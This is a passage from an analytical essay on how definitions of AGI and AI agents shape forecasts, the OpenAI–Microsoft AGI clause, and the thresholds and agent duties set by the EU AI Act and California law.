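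Definitions matter most in forecasts about the whole economy, where respondents have to imagine the last job being automated, and least where everyone is extending the same measurement. Among AI Impacts' respondents, changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the date by 56 to 104 years, more than any other difference found in these surveys. On Metaculus, the date for the harder question is only about four years later than the date for the weak one. When forecasters extend METR's trend, their beliefs about the rate affect the date more than the choice between one work-year and three. These results can't be soundly reduced to one percentage for how much of the difference between forecasts comes from definitions and another for how much comes from beliefs.

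### Whether a vague destination matters

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, argued that a vague definition matters little when the goal is far away and more as it gets closer, just as someone driving from Rome to Paris doesn't need a street address until they reach the outskirts of Paris.

METR's time horizons suggest that the choice of definition matters more to a forecast as agents improve. In 2023, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, about 15 doublings short of one work-year. Requiring three work-years instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, about a tenth of that distance, which a forecaster could reasonably ignore. From a horizon of 16 hours, one work-year is seven doublings away, and the same 1.6 doublings are nearly a quarter of the distance. When an agent reaches a one-year horizon, people who require one year and people who require three will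 disagree about whether the milestone has been reached.

A sceptic can reply that the definitions of AGI describe different goals, not one goal with vague boundaries, so a system can meet one definition while making little progress toward another. Aguilera Briones supports this view. He compares "Levels of AGI", the AGI Score and Chollet's measure and concludes that "they are three quantities", not three estimates of the same one. He also doubts that more evidence about what systems can do will end the dispute.

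The surveys give the sceptic some support. In 2016 researchers thought high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away, and the gap between their forecasts for it and for full automation was already 77 years, so vague definitions mattered a great deal even when the technology seemed far off. However, much of that gap may come from misreading.

Irving's argument works well for people who mean the same kind of achievement and differ only over how much of it to require, as Kokotajlo's earlier and later definitions do. The sceptic is right about people who mean different kinds of achievement. For example, better agents that never learn on the job would get closer to the automated coder but not to the 100% AGI Score, which requires lasting memory. Even so, people may not need to choose a definition yet. A government that expects some sort of powerful AI within ten years can start training inspectors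 now, though it can't write a law that takes effect "when AGI arrives" until it chooses a definition.

### Writing a question that survives a dispute

The trouble with these questions suggests some rules for anyone who writes a new one.

1. Keep the word "AGI" out of the criteria. Metaculus could rename its easier milestone because the tests, not the name, decide the result.
2. State whether the question is about what is possible, what someone has demonstrated or what people are using. Then ask a few respondents to explain the question in their own words, since AI Impacts' instruction about adoption may not have worked.
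3. Specify the version of the test, the harness, the number of attempts, the cost limit and the success rate.
4. Decide what happens if nobody runs the test. Otherwise a "no" could mean that systems failed or that nobody tried.
5. Name the judges in advance and exclude people who would profit from the answer. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which depended on agreement among "industry experts", one trader refused to bet because such experts are biased.
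6. Don't accept a developer's statement without a demonstration that outsiders can check.
7. If the question asks what experts will say, report the answer in those terms.
8. Use both answer formats, a year for a given probability and a probability for a given year, and publish the two results separately.
9. Apply the question to existing systems and past announcements before publishing it. If its author can't say how it would treat Astra or Brockman's remark, the criteria aren't finished.

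The question "Will a company announce AGI by the end of 2028?" doesn't depend on what any system can do, and it's unclear whether Brockman's personal opinion in September 2026 would count as an announcement. A better version would be "By 31 December 2028, will an evaluator with no financial tie to the developer report that one AI system on public sale completed at least 80 of 100 unpublished software projects, in one attempt each and without human help?" The rules would require that each project had taken a paid professional at least 40 hours and that the evaluator publish its harness and costs. They would void the question if nobody ran such a test. A "yes" would show that agents can do long programming jobs reliably. Someone who wanted to know about AGI would also need similar questions about law, medicine and learning on the job.

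## Agents and AGI in laws and contracts

A contract binds the companies that signed it even if it is badly written. For years, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. It is the only known contract of this kind, and the companies changed the test for AGI more than once before apparently dropping the test.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

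When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology under that licence if OpenAI achieved AGI.

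OpenAI's published definition of AGI, in its 2018 Charter, is too vague to settle a dispute. Its agreement with Microsoft avoided this problem by letting OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). But a declaration by OpenAI would have been poor evidence about the technology, since OpenAI could use it to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early.

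A 2023 agreement reportedly introduced a financial test for AGI. According to documents The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison asks whether this test had become the whole definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the older wording, so a system would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

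Suppose OpenAI had built a program that did nothing but design drugs and could earn $100 billion. It would be AGI if profit was the whole test, but not if profit was an extra condition. Either version could also exclude a system that did every job well but earned little because competitors sold something similar at cost.

The profit test could have been hard to apply. Accountants can add up profits already earned, but the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate them, and the parties could have argued for years about what a new system would earn. The test did protect Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, since OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. But it also meant that the contract defined AGI by profit, which is far removed from intelligence.

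In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The revised terms also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

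The panel protected Microsoft against a self-serving declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the announcement didn't specify the panel's members or the standard they would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but they didn't say what it was. The published terms also gave the panel no way to act before OpenAI made a declaration.

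As published, the terms of 27 April 2026 removed the remaining dependence on AGI. OpenAI (2026) says its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* conclude that the AGI clause is gone. That is the natural reading, but the full contract is private.

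If the October 2025 terms had still applied in September 2026 and OpenAI had declared GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, the panel would have had to rule on the claim. If the panel had agreed, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods. Under the April 2026 terms, the same declaration would have changed none of the published terms, so OpenAI gave up nothing under them when Brockman left the question "up to the reader".

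The companies reportedly dropped the clause because of a commercial disagreement, not because nobody could define AGI. The Decoder, citing The Information, says the renegotiation began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. The new terms use dates and a payment cap, which any court can apply, but they no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves AGI. Even if OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that transforms the economy, the length of Microsoft's licence will not change.

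### What the EU's AI Act defines

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines 68 terms, but not "agent" or "AGI". It does define two broader terms, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out.

An **AI system** is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, lists autonomy among seven main elements of this definition, following non-binding guidelines from the Commission.

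Autonomy does little to narrow this definition, because the text sets no minimum level. A chatbot that answers one question qualifies, and so does a model that issues refunds in a loop, so the definition does not separate agents from other AI systems. The word "infers" does exclude some systems. A thermostat probably does not qualify, because a person gave it the rule that links temperature to the switch. The refund workflow probably qualifies even though a programmer fixed its steps, because the language model inside it works out how to sort each email.

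A **general-purpose AI model** is one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This legal definition of generality is loose because it doesn't list the tasks, set a minimum number, or compare the model with people. To make it usable, Commission guidelines give an indicative test, summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A model is likely to count if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or audio.

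Some of these models are subject to additional rules because they pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The main condition for this classification is that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to meet this condition if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The size of these numbers is easier to see with an example. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for each weight and each token. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, would have needed

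6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is 63 times the indicative level for a general-purpose model, but about two thirds of the level at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

"High-impact" is also a relative standard, unlike any of the definitions of AGI. The European Commission notes that which models qualify may change as the state of the art advances. This keeps the standard from going out of date, but meeting it doesn't show how capable a model is in absolute terms. The best model of a weak generation would qualify, and a model that qualified one year might no longer qualify the next.

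A developer can count training operations before anyone agrees on what intelligence is, but the count has two weaknesses as a measure of ability. First, developers need less and less computing power to get the same result. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later by one that takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. The Act allows for this by requiring the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary. Second, the count leaves out the harness, which can change a model's results a great deal, as it did for Astra.

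The Act addresses the second problem by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. The criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. These criteria come close to the definitions of both AGI and agency, but the Commission weighs them rather than requiring a model to meet them.

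California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, but it describes the company rather than the model, so two developers could train identical models and have different duties.

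### How the Act treats an agent

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* (2026) acknowledges that people use the term "agent" inconsistently, but finds broad agreement that an agent must take in information from its environment and act in ways that may affect it. This is close to Russell and Norvig's definition. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the Act's rules for both apply. A note from the law firm ECIJA, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), reported this guidance in May.

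Take the model that handles a shop's refunds in a loop.

1. **The model.** The company that developed the language model has the duties of a general-purpose model's provider. If the model poses systemic risk, those duties include managing risks from its autonomous abilities and from its use in agents.
2. **The system.** The company that adds the harness and sells the result under its own name is the provider of an AI system. The shop that uses it is the "deployer".
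3. **Contact with people.** The agent writes to customers, so its provider must design it to disclose that it is AI. This duty began on 2 August 2026.
4. **The use.** Refunds are not among the high-risk uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement. If the provider sold the same agent for screening job applicants, it would have to meet the stricter requirements that start on 2 December 2027.

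The third step contains a rule for agents. According to DLA Piper (2026), Commission guidelines adopted in July 2026 cover agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and identify the person it is acting for. A chatbot that answers its own user has no one else to identify. The rule therefore depends on agency in the older legal sense of representing someone, and applying it does not require measuring autonomy or intelligence.

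Providers often can't know in advance whom an agent will contact. In that case, DLA Piper says the agent should disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is possible, while Mayer Brown says it should do so wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The two standards may have the same effect on an agent that can email anyone, but they could lead to quite different designs for one that mostly exchanges data with other programs.

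The fourth step creates a problem for general systems, because high-risk status depends on the purpose the provider states. Under draft guidance from May 2026, as Mayer Brown describes it, officials will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses. A company that advertises an agent as able to do any office job would thus be advertising a high-risk system, unless its documents excluded recruitment and similar uses. The software would be the same in either case, so the extra duties depend on how general the company claims the system is rather than on any measurement of its generality.

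Under the same draft guidance, an AI system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. A system that only does preparatory work for a human decision, such as directing an official to relevant records, may be exempt from high-risk status. One that makes a specific recommendation has a "decisive role" and is not exempt. A program that ranks job applicants would therefore be high-risk if its scores were the main input to the decision, even though an employer makes the appointment. Under Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, the same program would be a tool, because it only displays its ranking. The test in the draft guidance is instead how much the output affects the person it is about.

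Agents may not need their own definition in the EU's AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the distinctive properties of agents, such as choosing tools, planning over several steps and adapting as they go, increase risks that the Act already covers in principle. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems. Bertuzzi's *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (2026) adds that the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks. The Commission calls its views preliminary.

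Leaving the term "agent" out of the Act has prevented one kind of evasion. If the Act applied only to agents as Bent defines them, a company could argue that its product had a fixed goal rather than an adaptive one, or that it kept no lasting record of its environment. Neither argument would help under the present wording, because the product would still be an AI system. But Bent is right that loose definitions enter policy quickly. She cites a non-profit's distinction, which writers on public policy had already begun to cite, between "agenticity", how well a system achieves complex goals with little supervision, and "agentiality", how far a user has authorised it to represent them. The distinction is useful for the disclosure rule, which concerns representation. A highly capable agent with no authority to represent anyone needs different rules from a simple booking program with full authority.

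### Three triggers for a duty

Lawmakers who want to impose a duty on advanced AI have to choose a trigger for it, such as a label like AGI, a measured capability, or a property like autonomy. Two systems from opposite corners of the earlier comparison show how each trigger would work: a driverless car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a general system like the proposed Scientist AI, which only answers questions. Training compute has its own row in the table because laws use it as a substitute for measuring capability.

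| Trigger | Driverless car | General system that only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The label "AGI" | No | No under OpenAI's Charter, possibly under the AGI Score |
| Measured capability | Only if the test covers driving | Yes, if the test can take the form of questions |
| Training compute | Only if its developers trained a very large model | Yes, if the model is large enough |
| Autonomy | Yes | No, until someone puts it in a loop |

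"AGI" works badly as a label in laws and contracts because the party best placed to apply it usually has a stake in the answer. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early when doing so would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft. If a law imposed costly inspections on any company that had built AGI, OpenAI would have a reason to deny it had done so, and could point out that its system failed one of the stricter definitions. A law that applied only to AGI would also miss a self-driving car, which can kill someone without being generally intelligent.

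A rule based on measured capability is better suited to dangers that come from what a system knows or can work out. Suppose a law required extra security for any model that could find serious flaws in banking software. The law would cover the answering system if it could describe the flaws, and it should, since a criminal could act on the description. But measured capability can depend on the harness used in the test. A rule that applied at 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would cover Astra with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness. The rule would have to name the harness or, better, count the best result that a competent evaluator could get. Otherwise a developer could stay below the threshold by testing its model badly.

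Supervision duties, such as keeping a log or giving a person the means to stop the system, should depend on whether the system is autonomous. That rule would cover the car but not the answering system, which has nothing to stop between answers. It would also cover a thermostat, so it needs a second condition based on how much harm the system could do. The rule also has to account for someone adding a loop to the answering system without its developer knowing.

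That is a good reason to divide the duties, as the EU does. The developer is responsible for what the model can do, and whoever builds the loop for what the model is allowed to do. Neither duty requires anyone to decide whether the system is AGI. The division is less clear when the developer sells both the model and the loop, or when a user adds the loop at home, since the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

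A label such as "AGI" could still have a modest use. A government might agree to hold a review whenever a leading company claimed to have built AGI, and a false claim would lead only to a few unnecessary meetings. Labels become a problem when rights or penalties follow from them automatically.

### Who controls the definition

Two definitions with the same wording can work very differently if, for one of them, a party to the contract decides when a system meets it. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones built a two-part framework around this point. The first part grades a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria.

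- Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth across domains that nobody can alter after seeing a system's results?
- Does it state whether autonomy is required, excluded or graded?
- Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as which humans?
- Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

The framework doesn't add these grades together, because a total would hide where definitions differ. OpenAI's Charter gets "partial" on all five criteria. The AGI Score and Chollet's measure both get "high" on testing, breadth and comparison, but "partial" on autonomy, because neither specifies whether performance in response to prompts is enough. A court would need to know that before ruling on a general system that only responds to prompts.

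The second part is an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones uses the OpenAI clause as an example. According to the available reports, one interested party at first controlled both the definition and its certification. In 2025 the companies moved part of the certification to an outside panel, and in 2026 they made the published payments independent of the result. He adds that the public documents don't explain why, or whether the panel still has any function.

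The EU's compute threshold does well in this audit because it was written by legislators, who don't sell models, and the Commission has a public procedure for changing it. It would be a poor definition of AGI, since a large model can be bad at most things. Aguilera Briones designed his criteria for settling disputes about whether a system qualifies, and he notes that a rule meant to trigger early precautions can reasonably allow false alarms. A threshold that catches some harmless models may be acceptable if it only requires a company to write a report, but not if it requires the company to stop selling the product.

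The framework is unvalidated and comes from a preprint by a single author. He chose the definitions, graded them and judged how well the exercise went, and no one has yet tested whether other people would give the same grades. He acknowledges these limits and discloses that he would benefit professionally if institutions adopted his wider research programme. The individual grades therefore deserve little weight, but the audit questions are still useful because anyone can answer them from public documents and check the answers.

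Definitions of AGI matter most to countries that import them. Aguilera Briones cites an index covering 19 Latin American countries, which together receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI but produce 6.6% of the world's economic output. Few of the companies and institutes that define AGI are there. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their AGI clause when it no longer suited them. A government that copied a company's definition into law could not take part in such a negotiation. If the company later changed the definition, the government would have to decide whether to follow. Aguilera Briones doesn't think every country should write its own definition. It would take fewer resources to adopt a shared one and keep enough expertise to test it, dispute it and reject revisions.
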